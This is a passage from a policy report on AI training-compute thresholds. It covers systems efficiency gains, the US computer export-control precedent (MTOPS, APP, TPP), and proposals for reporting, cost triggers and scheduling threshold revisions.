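The three gains multiply to the total. Only the last, 4.5-fold over seven years, is a systems gain, and it depends on a guess about how many passes GPT-2's training made through its data. Epoch AI's database assumes 20 passes, which would double the original run's operations to 1.9 × 10^21. Its utilization would then have been 24%, and the systems gain only 2.1-fold, while the reduction in operations would rise to 44-fold. Any increase in the original run's operation count attributes more of the total gain to algorithms and data and less to systems.

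Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, made a similar calculation for Karpathy's $672 replication of GPT-2 in 2024. He divided the fall in cost from GPT-2 by an 11-fold fall in hardware prices and a threefold fall in operations, which left a factor of 2.25 for everything else. But he used the H100's FP8 peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second, which is right only if the replication trained in FP8. With the 16-bit peak, hardware improved 5.5-fold and the remainder doubles to 4.5. He warns that the underlying data could be off by a factor of four.

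Software gains appear to have come mostly before 2024. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small GPT-2 to a fixed loss on eight H100s. The time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to three minutes a year later, then to 2 minutes 20 seconds later in 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Gundlach used AI models to estimate the operations behind each record and found that nearly all of the improvement came from doing fewer of them. Everything else contributed a speedup of about 1.1-fold. The competition's starting code already used kernel fusion, FlashAttention and a compiler, which left little waste to remove. It also ran on a single server, which avoided the delays that slow large clusters.

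Karpathy's leaderboard shows the same pattern. Switching to FP8, along with a slightly different model, cut training time from 3.04 hours to 2.91 on eight chips. A month later, a change of dataset cut it from 2.76 hours to 2.02 on the same chips, saving several times as much time (nanochat).

### Systems gains since 2020

Together with the controlled tests and production runs, these studies allow a rough estimate for the period from the end of 2020 to the end of 2026. The estimate needs separate figures for utilization and number format because developers can change one without the other.

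If Epoch AI's utilization trend continued to 2026, it gives a gain of about 1.8-fold over six years (1.1^6), with an interval of 1.0- to 3.0-fold (1.0^6 to 1.2^6). The GPT-2 case, at 2.1- to 4.5-fold over seven years, is equivalent to about 1.9- to 3.6-fold over six. That runs from near the middle of Epoch AI's interval to somewhat above its top, but the case involves a small model on a single server.

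The figures for number format start from 16 bits, which large developers already used in 2020. The low figure is 1.0, because some developers still train in 16-bit formats and a large NVIDIA run gained no speed from shorter ones. The high figure is 2.8, which combines a doubling of speed from FP8 with the 42% that NVIDIA gained by moving its benchmark runs to FP4. The middle figure is 1.5, which assumes that a typical developer gets half of the extra speed FP8 offers.

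| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Number format | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Both together | 1.0 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| Average per year | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.43 |

The high case is too high for almost any developer. It implies that chips running at 20% of their 16-bit peak in 2020 would now run at 168%, and even NVIDIA's tuned GPT-3 benchmark reached only 91% on the H100. A rise from 20% to 91%, or about 4.5-fold, is a more realistic upper limit. The most plausible gain is two- to threefold, or 12–20% a year.

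Estimates of the pace of systems gains vary by type of study. NVIDIA's software made the same chips 27% faster in a year. Epoch AI's trend across models is 10% a year, while utilization in published runs fell from 46% for PaLM in 2022 to about 20% for two large runs in 2026. Much of the difference arises because NVIDIA kept the chip and model fixed, while developers of real models changed both and lost some of their earlier gains. A gain of 27% a year on each generation therefore doesn't compound across generations. The production figures may be the better guide for large developers now, in which case the true gain since 2020 is nearer the bottom of the range.

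The next table sets the middle estimate beside the other sources of growth, assuming that each yearly rate held for six years.

| Source of growth | Per year | Over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-time in the largest runs | 2.6-fold | 300-fold |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 8-fold |
| Algorithms and data, Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 500-fold |
| Algorithms and data, Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 90-fold |
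| Systems gains, middle estimate | 1.18-fold | 2.7-fold |

Six years of systems gains have added about as much training as one year's growth in chip-time. Algorithmic progress has also added more than systems gains, unless the estimates of it are badly wrong. Even the 1.6-fold a year that Gundlach measured on GPT-2, with data held constant, compounds to 17-fold over six years. Whitfill's most pessimistic correction would lower algorithmic progress to about 1.1-fold a year, about as fast as utilization has improved, but it conflicts with the recent benchmark studies.

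Chip-time only approximates spending. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Those totals include serving customers and running experiments, so they don't measure growth in the budgets for single training runs.

These proportions mean that most of the change relevant to an operations threshold comes from hardware and algorithmic progress rather than systems gains. The EU's 10^25 figure dates from 2023. In the three years since, systems gains at the middle rate would have let a fixed cluster perform about 1.6 times as many operations, while Ho and colleagues' rate of algorithmic progress would have cut the operations needed for a given capability more than 20-fold. Systems gains vary widely between companies, though. A developer that raises utilization from 11% to 40% immediately gets 3.6 times as much training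 from its chips, more than the typical gain for the whole period.

### Counting the same gain twice

Multiplying figures that overlap overstates total progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies gains from better hardware, larger investment and better algorithms to estimate that "effective compute" grows about 10-fold a year. This works if the compute figure is the observed growth in operations, about fourfold a year, and the algorithmic figure counts only savings in operations. Multiplying by a further factor for utilization would count those gains twice, because the observed operations already reflect how well developers used their chips.

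Number formats cause the same problem. The gain from FP8 already appears as either hardware progress or higher utilization, depending on which peak speed an analyst uses, so a separate allowance for precision counts it twice. Gundlach's two possible answers for GPT-2, 2.25 and 4.5, differ for this reason.

Cost figures need the most care. The 600-fold fall in the cost of GPT-2 already includes cheaper chips, better utilization, better algorithms and better data, so multiplying it by any of these gains would count that gain twice. Prices for using trained models have a similar overlap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of algorithmic progress, with halving times of eight, six and seven and a half months, and argues that their agreement means little because they describe quite different things. One is based on the prices companies charge for open models,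 after dividing out the fall in hardware prices. Software that serves answers faster also lowers those prices, so the estimate may include systems gains that Ho and colleagues leave out.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools that price-based estimate, about 3.2-fold a year, with three estimates based on training to get 2.5-fold. Including serving software is reasonable for his question, which is how much work a fixed stock of chips can do when running finished models. But the pooled figure is a poor guide to how fast an operations threshold erodes, because a developer can cut the cost of running a model without changing the compute used to train it.

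## Changing what is measured and the precedent of computer export controls

When a threshold drifts, regulators can change its number or change what the number measures. From 1991 to 2006, American export officials rated computers by one measure of speed and repeatedly raised the limit as computers got faster. They then replaced the measure.

### Millions of theoretical operations per second

Exporters needed a licence to sell powerful computers to countries like China and Russia, whose militaries could use them for work such as designing nuclear weapons. Officials rated each computer by its Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), its top speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like the peak performance of an AI chip, CTP was calculated from the machine's design, so nobody had to run a test.

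Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), reviewed the system several times. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes the version the government introduced in January 1996, which sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters could sell freely to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, and almost nothing to tier 4, which included Iran. The table shows the limits for tier 3, a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

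| Date | Sales to tier 3 needed a licence above |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| Until August 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) |

The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in six years. Each change had to go to Congress with a justification, and some did not take effect for months. According to *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of the Commerce Department's annual report on export controls, the changes of August 2000 took full effect only in the next fiscal year because Congress required a waiting period.

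Officials set the limits by forecasting what manufacturers would soon sell in large numbers. The fastest mass-market processor in August 2000 had a rating of 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). Manufacturers expected to sell computers with eight newer processors and a rating of 26,000 by early 2001, so officials set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000.

### What the auditors criticised

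GAO reported in 1998 that the government had loosened the controls without working out what the newly available computers would let other countries do. The government had based the 1996 limits on a Stanford University study, which concluded that nobody could control the spread of computers rated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. GAO found no empirical evidence behind that conclusion, and officials couldn't explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers. The number of export licences for computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

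By 2000 the auditors had a more basic objection, that the limit applied to each machine separately. A buyer could link many small, unlicensed computers into a cluster, and clusters built from ordinary parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. The government's justification also covered only 22 military uses, although a government-sponsored study listed 172 that ran on computers rated at up to 28,000 MTOPS.

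GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the next increase, in January 2001, was also inadequately justified. A year later, after a request from a coalition of computer companies, the President raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS on the grounds that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be widely available. GAO contacted the ten manufacturers on the government's list, and its *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The report also criticised the government for still using MTOPS, which officials and industry had called outdated two years earlier.

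The MTOPS measure depended too heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out the time needed to fetch data from memory or exchange it between processors. Government and industry experts who met in December 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. They still considered MTOPS usable for single processors, but advised officials to re-examine any such measure every two years.

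CTP had another fault, similar to the number-format problem in AI. It counted operations on short numbers as well as long ones, and by the early 2000s even cheap processors had special circuits for short numbers, which they used for sound and video. The formula therefore overstated ordinary computers' scientific computing performance by up to a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

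Agreeing on a replacement for MTOPS took years. GAO's experts had suggested counting processors, but the computer industry had no agreed definition of a processor. Adding memory speed to the formula would have required more confidential data from manufacturers. In February 2003, the Congressional Research Service (2003) found no consensus on what should replace MTOPS, or whether anything should.

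### Adjusted Peak Performance

The United States and Japan proposed a new measure in 2005. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, accepted it, and it took effect in American law on 24 April 2006. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) adds up the weighted speeds of a computer's processors:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + …

R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of 64-bit additions and multiplications per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. APP is expressed in weighted teraflops (WT). The weights reflect the share of peak speed that each kind of processor had typically reached on important applications, so APP includes a rough estimate of utilization.

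The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives several examples. An AMD Opteron processor that runs at 2.6 billion cycles a second and performs two operations per cycle has a speed of 0.0052 trillion operations per second and a weighted speed of 0.00156 WT. About 480 of these processors reach the limit of 0.75 WT. A processor in the Cray X1E, a vector supercomputer, has a weighted speed of 0.0163 WT, so about 46 reach the limit.

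The new formula dealt with the short-number problem by ignoring every operation below 64 bits. It mostly left clusters out. If a buyer joins computers with a standard network such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, only the fastest single computer counts. A cluster of 4,096 Opterons, four to a machine, rates 0.00624 WT on Ethernet, while 4,096 Opterons in a Cray XT3, which has its own special network, rate 6.39 WT. The bureau had decided that ordinary clusters could not be controlled, since Chinese ones already appeared on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

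When the bureau changed the measure, it set a new limit of 0.75 WT rather than converting the old one. It chose this limit to cover the specialized machines it was concerned about and release cheaper ones from control, and it expected fewer licence applications as a result. For some smaller limits, it took a chip at the old limit, applied the new formula and rounded up. For example, it used the Intel 386 to convert a limit of 6 MTOPS to 0.00001 WT.

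### Total Processing Performance

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is unsuitable for AI chips because it gives a processor that can't do 64-bit arithmetic a rating of zero, however fast it is. When the United States began restricting exports of AI chips in 2022, it adopted Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Officials soon had to correct TPP as well, as Hawkins and Vuduc (2025) note in *Back to Bits*. The first version used the bit length of a calculation's inputs or outputs, whichever was longer, and the revised version uses only that of the inputs.

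In trillions of operations per second, the H100's rating comes out almost the same in two formats:

FP16: 989 × 16 = 15,824

FP8: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

When halving the precision doubles the speed, TPP, the product of the two, stays the same apart from rounding. TPP rises when speed increases by a larger factor than precision falls. The GB300 is six times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, so its TPP is 1.5 times as high in FP4 (6 × 4 = 24, against 16).

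Accounting for bit length would also settle the ambiguity in the 2024 draft's reporting limit for clusters. Under that limit, the number of H100s a company can own without reporting depends on the number format. A limit of 1.6 × 10^21 bit-operations per second would correspond to about 101,000 H100s in either format.

### How far the precedent reaches

The US government revised the MTOPS limit on computer exports seven times between 1993 and 2002, but it took more than five years to replace the measure after GAO reported that experts considered it invalid. Raising the limit was easier than replacing the measure, and it let officials postpone that decision. AI regulators could likewise keep raising compute thresholds instead of changing what they measure, although in California and New York even changing the number requires a new law.

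The case also shows that a simple measure can be preferable to a more accurate one. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted some inaccuracy to get a rating that was easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit. Peak performance meets those conditions, which helps explain why it remained in use through every revision.

However, MTOPS and APP measured the performance of computers, while the AI laws in force count the operations used to train a model. Buyers could get around a limit on individual machines by linking many small ones, but linking chips doesn't reduce the operations count, because it includes the work of every chip. The closest AI equivalent to the export limits is a threshold on a cluster's computing capacity, which a company could avoid by dividing its chips among clusters below the limit or connecting them with slower links.

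Export officials also knew which machines they wanted to control and chose the formula's weights to separate them from the rest. AI regulators have no comparable list of dangerous designs, so they would have to choose a formula knowing less about what it should cover. Because the government never properly assessed how the exported computers affected national security, the case provides no evidence that either measure improved it.

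### Weighting operations by bit length

Regulators could apply the TPP method to training totals by counting an FP8 operation as half an FP16 operation and an FP4 operation as a quarter. The total for a training run on a given cluster would then grow at about the same rate in any format, so developers wouldn't reach the threshold sooner by switching to a lower-precision format.

The strongest objection is that low-precision operations are worth much more in training than their bit length suggests. In the experiments described earlier, an FP4 operation was worth 79–92% as much as a BF16 one, and FP8 operations had close to full value. The table applies both weightings to the cluster that performs 10^25 BF16 operations in 60 days.

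| Format | Operations in 60 days | Total weighted by bit length | Total weighted by value to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| FP8, at twice the BF16 speed | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | about 2.0 × 10^25 |
| FP4, with the 42% gain from MLPerf | 2.8 × 10^25 | 0.7 × 10^25 | 2.2–2.6 × 10^25 |
| FP4, at twice the FP8 speed | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3.2–3.7 × 10^25 |

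The developer in the third row gets more than twice as much useful training as the BF16 developer but falls below the threshold. Bit-length weighting would fail to count most of the extra capability from low precision, and the undercount would grow as developers moved to shorter formats. Equal counting is off by at most a fifth for FP4, while bit-length weighting is off by a factor of three or more.

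Regulators would also need rules for calculations that mix formats. Under the current version of TPP, an FP4 multiplication with a BF16 or FP32 result counts as 4 bits, but under the first version it would have counted as 16 or 32. Converting a threshold to bit-operations would depend on which format lawmakers had in mind. A threshold of 10^25 operations becomes 1.6 × 10^26 bit-operations for 16-bit training and 3.2 × 10^26 for FP32.

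Bit-length weighting makes much more sense for capacity thresholds, which concern what a cluster's hardware could do and say nothing about any particular model.

### Measuring information

Hawkins and Vuduc, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, propose a more general unit, the bit. They treat a computer like a communication line and measure how much information about the inputs survives in the output. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and an eight-bit number carries eight bits if all 256 values are equally likely.

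The formal quantity is the mutual information between inputs X and outputs Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the inputs before the output is known, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A program that always gives the same output scores zero, and comparing two numbers to see which is larger scores at most one bit. The measure of the hardware is the highest score an operation can reach with the most favourable inputs. Multiplying that score by operations per second gives a speed in bits per second.

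Because the exact value is difficult to calculate, Hawkins and Vuduc suggest approximating it by the total length of the inputs or of the outputs, whichever is smaller. This is close to TPP, and they regard it as a theoretical justification for the government's measure. Their measure also settles some disputes about counting. If a number is known in advance to be zero, multiplying by it resolves no uncertainty and is not counted, whereas Casper and colleagues would count the multiplication because the hardware carries it out.

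The refinement changes little for ordinary chips. Some formats waste bit patterns on duplicate codes for "not a number", which reduces the capacity of FP16 by about 2% and that of one common FP8 format by less than 1%. The unit would matter more for unusual hardware, such as analogue chips that make random errors, because errors reduce the information that gets through.

For training thresholds, the proposal has the same weakness as bit-length weighting, since the information that passes through a chip doesn't measure what the model learns. The approximation also depends on how the software stores results. An FP16 multiplication and an FP8 multiplication each score 16 bits if both formats keep a 16-bit result, but they score 32 and 16 if both keep a 32-bit result. The exact version would require developers to record the actual numbers their chips process during training, which no regulator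 has asked for. Hawkins and Vuduc propose the unit for rating computers and don't discuss AI laws.

### Tracking achieved speed

A capacity threshold based on peak speed gives the same rating to clusters that do very different amounts of work. Better software can put idle capacity to use without new chips, and officials who track only peak speed would miss the gain. Comparisons are also becoming harder as companies adopt new kinds of chip, some of which keep all their memory on the chip and spend less time waiting for data. These are the main reasons for tracking achieved performance instead.

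Export officials considered and rejected a version of this idea. Their technical advisers looked at rating computers by Linpack, a standard test of how fast a machine solves a large set of equations. GAO reported that a different operating system would change the score, and that an exporter might not know which one the buyer would install. Industry representatives doubted that companies would ever agree on a test, and thought designers would find ways around any test they did agree on. Software tuning alone could double the performance of some programs, according to the bureau's guide to APP.

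The more serious objection is that a threshold based on achieved speed lets inefficient companies own more chips before they have to report. Suppose a law required companies to report clusters that achieve 4 × 10^19 operations per second, which is 40% of the limit in the 2024 draft. A company at 40% utilization would have to report once it had about 101,000 H100s. A company at 11% could own about 368,000 before reporting, and a software update could then more than triple its achieved speed overnight.

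Some of GAO's experts suggested the opposite approach, rating each computer at the highest speed its owner could reach by filling its empty processor slots. Peak performance is a similar measure for AI clusters, since it shows what a company could do with better software. Achieved speed is more useful as a supplement. A regulator that knew both figures could estimate how soon a cluster might finish a run of 10^26 operations and how much sooner it might finish with better software.

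### Reporting utilization and number format

A threshold counted in operations already reflects the speed the chips achieve, but outsiders have trouble checking that speed. In their study for the Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues propose that developers submit two estimates, one based on the hardware and one based on the model's design. Before training, a developer would report the number and type of chips in each phase, the expected utilization, the number format, and the shortest and longest planned duration. Afterwards it would supply utilization records. For clusters of 100,000 chips, where something breaks about every half hour, Erben and colleagues suggest accepting averages instead of a log for every chip.

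A hardware estimate on its own is easy to manipulate, because the utilization figure usually comes from the developer. Take the 10,000 H100s running for 90 days, which could perform 7.7 × 10^25 operations at their FP16 peak. Suppose they train a model with 250 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The design estimate is

6 × (250 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP

so true utilization is 39%. The table shows what happens if the developer reports a lower figure. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which Erben and colleagues suggest as the official total.

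| Reported utilization | Hardware estimate | Design estimate ÷ hardware estimate | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (true) | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 12% | 9.2 × 10^24 | 3.3 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 7% | 5.4 × 10^24 | 5.6 | 9.1 × 10^24 |
| 3% | 2.3 × 10^24 | 13 | 4.3 × 10^24 |

If regulators looked only at the hardware estimate, the developer could stay below the EU threshold by reporting 12%. That figure wouldn't look absurd, since xAI's whole fleet averaged about 11%. Regulators could detect the problem by checking the design estimate, which is more than three times as high as the hardware estimate.

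But the cross-check works only if regulators act on a gap of that size. Erben and colleagues treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That is too generous, because honest estimates differ by at most a factor of two. The developer that reports 7% would pass this test with an official total below 10^25. A better rule would be to ask for an explanation whenever the two estimates differ by more than a factor of two.

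Even that rule would miss a developer that trains in FP8 but enters the FP16 peak. This mistake halves the hardware estimate, but estimates made without mistakes can differ by the same amount. Regulators therefore need the report to list the number format separately.

The strongest objection is that a dishonest developer can falsify both estimates. If it reported 12% utilization and only 6.1 trillion tokens, both estimates would come to about 9.2 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing documents can't detect consistent fraud. They suggest also using electricity use to infer how many hours the chips ran, but that would not expose this fraud because the developer reported its chip-hours truthfully. Utilization readings from the chips themselves would be better evidence. The counters that NVIDIA's engineers tested were accurate enough on large runs to distinguish 39% from 12%,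 although a regulator would need some assurance that nobody had altered the records.

Developers may also object to disclosing the size of their models and training data, which they treat as trade secrets. Casper and colleagues list the security risk of sending such information to regulators as one drawback of detailed accounting. The EU, at least, would need no new law for this, because the Commission can already request this documentation under Article 91 of the AI Act.

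### Separate triggers for cost and compute

Casper and colleagues propose bringing a model into scope when it exceeds either a cost limit or a compute limit, which also means each limit can catch models that the other misses. A developer that buys training data generated by another company's model usually can't find out how much computation went into it, but does know the price. Conversely, a discounted or subsidized price can hide a large amount of computing that an operations count would reveal.

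Erben and colleagues are sceptical of cost thresholds. They find it unclear whether the total should include salaries and failed experiments, and estimates of training cost are very uncertain. The price of computation also falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year in their figures. If systems gains add the middle estimate of 1.18-fold a year, the number of operations a fixed sum buys would grow about 1.6-fold a year, or tenfold over five years.

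With separate triggers, developers that spend their money on computing would soon reach the compute trigger before the cost trigger. At 40% utilization in FP16, $100 million currently rents enough H100s for 7.9 × 10^25 operations. A year later, at those rates, it would rent enough for 1.3 × 10^26, which is above a threshold of 10^26 operations. The cost trigger would gradually stop mattering for these developers but would still cover those that spend heavily on data.

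The harder problem is that a cost trigger penalizes inefficiency. At 11% utilization, $100 million buys only 2.2 × 10^25 operations, so a developer with poor software would be regulated for a model trained with less than a quarter of the operations needed to reach the compute trigger. Regulators could avoid this by applying the cost trigger only to data and outside services, where nobody can count the operations, and using the compute trigger for a developer's own chips.

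## Raising, lowering or scheduling the threshold

A regulator that keeps using a training-compute threshold still has to set it and decide when to change it. Some proposals would raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow, and others would lower it as better methods make smaller runs more capable. Some critics think no compute threshold will work for long.

To compare these proposals, suppose a developer rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days, at a cost of about $19 million. At 20% utilization in FP16, the chips perform 7.7 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. The developer then improves its training software, which raises utilization to 40%. It can now train the same model in 45 days, or use the full 90 days and reach 1.5 × 10^25 operations, crossing the EU threshold after about 58 days.

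### Raising the threshold with the frontier

Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 operations for the EU because they think its purpose is to give regulators early notice of new capabilities, which they expect to appear first in the largest training runs. They also argue that evaluating a model takes scarce expertise, and that a low threshold could make it harder for research institutions and small developers to offer models in Europe.

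The practical case depends on how many models will pass 10^25 operations, and their own forecast was too uncertain to settle this, ranging from 25 to 2,007 models across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Kumar and Manning (2025) made a narrower forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected that the world's AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, assigned 30–40% of it to training released models, and divided that amount among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023.

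| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Forecast (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 |

On average, that is about 36 new models a year above 10^25 and 21 above 10^26, and the number rises every year. Even a threshold of 10^26 would therefore soon capture more than the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues have in mind. The medians are probably too low, because the database that Kumar and Manning used leaves out less prominent models, but some of the models counted will never be on sale in the EU.

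The EU's model evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With 15 new models a year, the unit could assign more than two people to each for the whole year, but with 36 models it could assign only one.

The relative threshold in the last row captures a stable number of models because of a regularity in the data. Models ten times as large receive about ten times as much compute in total, so each tenfold band of model sizes contains roughly the same number of models. If this holds exactly, the number of new models above a threshold each year is

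N = ln(F) ÷ s

where F is the size of the largest run divided by the threshold, and s is the largest run's share of all training compute. Kumar and Manning let s vary between 5% and 50%. At 16%, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run captures ln(10) ÷ 0.16, or about 14 models.

By the same formula, which is only a rough guide, if every developer doubled its throughput and trained models twice as large, a fixed threshold would capture about four more models a year. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would capture no additional models, because the largest run would also double. At the middle estimate of 1.18-fold a year, systems gains add about one model to the number captured each year, while overall growth in compute adds about nine.

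Erben and colleagues compare several ways of scheduling changes to the threshold. A formula that tied the threshold to the largest known run would need no decisions, but it would make planning harder for developers and encourage companies to disclose information strategically. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest known run, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations would set it at 5 × 10^25. A leading company that then announced a run of 10^27 would double the threshold, and could release mid-sized models without notifying anyone. Reviews at fixed dates are more predictable, though developers might time their training around them. Continuous assessment by an expert body can respond fastest, but it may surprise developers in the middle of a run.

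They suggest reviews twice a year. Experts would keep watch between reviews and could call one early. Because training runs take two to six months, regulators would also publish the range in which they expect the next threshold to fall. Each review would have to allow for the compute used in the largest runs to roughly double before the next one. Reviewers could ignore systems gains at the middle rate, because these add only about 9% in six months, well within the 30% error that the Commission allows in developers' estimates.

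The plan assumes that training compute grows faster than algorithms improve. Erben and colleagues list the reverse as one of two developments that could make the plan fail, because dangerous capabilities would then appear in models trained with far less compute than the largest runs. Algorithms may already be improving faster than compute grows. Epoch AI's best guess for 2026 is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, about twice as fast as the largest runs grow. According to Anthropic, a threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, unless the Commission had designated them individually.

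A threshold of 10^26 would make the software improvement irrelevant for the developer with 5,000 chips, because its cluster would need 585 days to reach that threshold even at 40% utilization.

### Lowering the threshold to follow a capability

A threshold meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability has to fall as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that, for monitored clusters, regulators have to lower the threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it.

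A regulator could also adjust the threshold for each developer's efficiency. It would choose a capability level that it considers risky and estimate how many operations a developer using standard methods needs to reach it. A developer with better methods would have to report at a proportionally lower number:

T_d = T × (C_d ÷ C_0)

The rule would set a developer's reporting threshold at T × C_d/C_0, where T is the standard threshold, C_d is the number of operations the developer needs to train a model of a given capability, and C_0 is the number that standard methods need. If the standard threshold is 10^26 operations and a company's methods need a fifth as many operations as standard ones, that company would report at 2 × 10^25. This would close the gap that lets a company with more efficient methods train an equally capable model without reporting it.

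A pure systems gain leaves C_d unchanged, so the developer's threshold does not change. But if the regulator judged efficiency by chip-hours, which are easier to observe, the developer would look twice as efficient and its threshold would mistakenly fall from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 operations. The developer's original model of 7.7 × 10^24 operations would then come into scope, even though its capabilities had not changed.

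The adjustment also requires knowing the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody does. *The Closing Window* cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. After two years, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 1.1 × 10^25 at the lowest rate and 2.8 × 10^22 at the highest. Experiments at frontier scale could narrow the range, but Erben and colleagues consider them prohibitively expensive. They raise the possibility of regulators funding smaller studies that change one component of a model at a time. Regulators would also have to keep revising C_0 as better methods became standard, and companies would have a reason to understate how good their methods are.

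For a reporting rule, simplicity probably matters more than this kind of precision. The rule's main purpose is to inform the regulator about the most powerful current models, whether or not they share a fixed level of capability. A single compute threshold identifies those models reasonably well, and each added condition makes the rule harder to enforce.

A lower threshold also covers many more models that pose little risk. Erben and colleagues expect that lowering the EU threshold would bring in many older models, so the law might need a second condition based on the date of development. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, after trying other regulatory tools. Ansari cites Puri's finding that models well below current thresholds can pose serious safety risks, but that lowering thresholds far enough to catch them would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

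Erben and colleagues note that society can build defences, some of them using AI, so a model that was risky when it was new may not be risky a few years later, even if its capabilities are the same. This is a reason to raise a threshold even when it is meant to track a capability.

### Relying less on compute

Other critics think that changing the number does not solve the problem. Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Ansari quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

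Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents Hooker's case to policymakers. It argues that compute doesn't determine capability, because data quality, fine-tuning and new designs matter too. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperforms the much larger Falcon 180B. The paper adds that capability doesn't determine risk, which also depends on the training data and how people use the model. A language model that searches a historical archive is less dangerous than a similar one that summarizes patients' notes in a hospital.

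The evidence for the first claim is weaker than it looks. It compares models by parameter count, but a small model trained on a lot of data can use more operations than a large model trained on little. It also compares newer models with older ones, so it mostly shows that methods improve over time. Among frontier models, Mertens and colleagues attributed 80–90% of performance to compute. The second claim is sound, but it applies mainly to harms such as bias and misinformation, which compute thresholds were not designed to catch.

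Cohere suggests replacing the fixed number with a rule that covers models scoring in the top percentiles on regularly updated benchmarks, with separate rankings for text, images and other types of model. The cutoff would adjust as models improved, whatever the reason for the improvement. If every developer doubled its throughput, about the same number of models would be in scope. The drawback is that a developer learns its model's score only after training. The developer with 5,000 chips would not know whether its larger model was in scope until it had spent the $19 million.

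Epoch AI, in a 2025 essay written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, describes three ways in which compute totals are becoming less informative:

- Some operations add more capability than others. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. The extra reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, although it isn't certain that OpenAI built one model from the other.
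- Some compute goes uncounted. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute that went into training the teacher.
- A model becomes more capable when a product gives it tools, such as a web browser, or more time to reason, neither of which requires more training.

Systems efficiency gains worsen the third problem. If software runs a finished model twice as fast, users can buy twice as much reasoning for the same money, while the model's training compute stays the same.

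Epoch AI concludes that updating the threshold would be enough only if better pretraining methods were the sole cause of drift. Nobody knows how much capability each newer method adds per operation or how the methods interact, so nobody can calculate the right correction. Epoch AI would still use compute to find models that deserve scrutiny, alongside benchmarks, expert testing and possibly rules for whole companies.

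Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in autumn 2024 after the governor of California had questioned thresholds, defends them as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do. Regulators would test only the models above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur to build a biological weapon. Without a filter, every new model would need these slow, expensive tests. That would cost start-ups the most, and thousands of tests would be on models that obviously pose no such risk.

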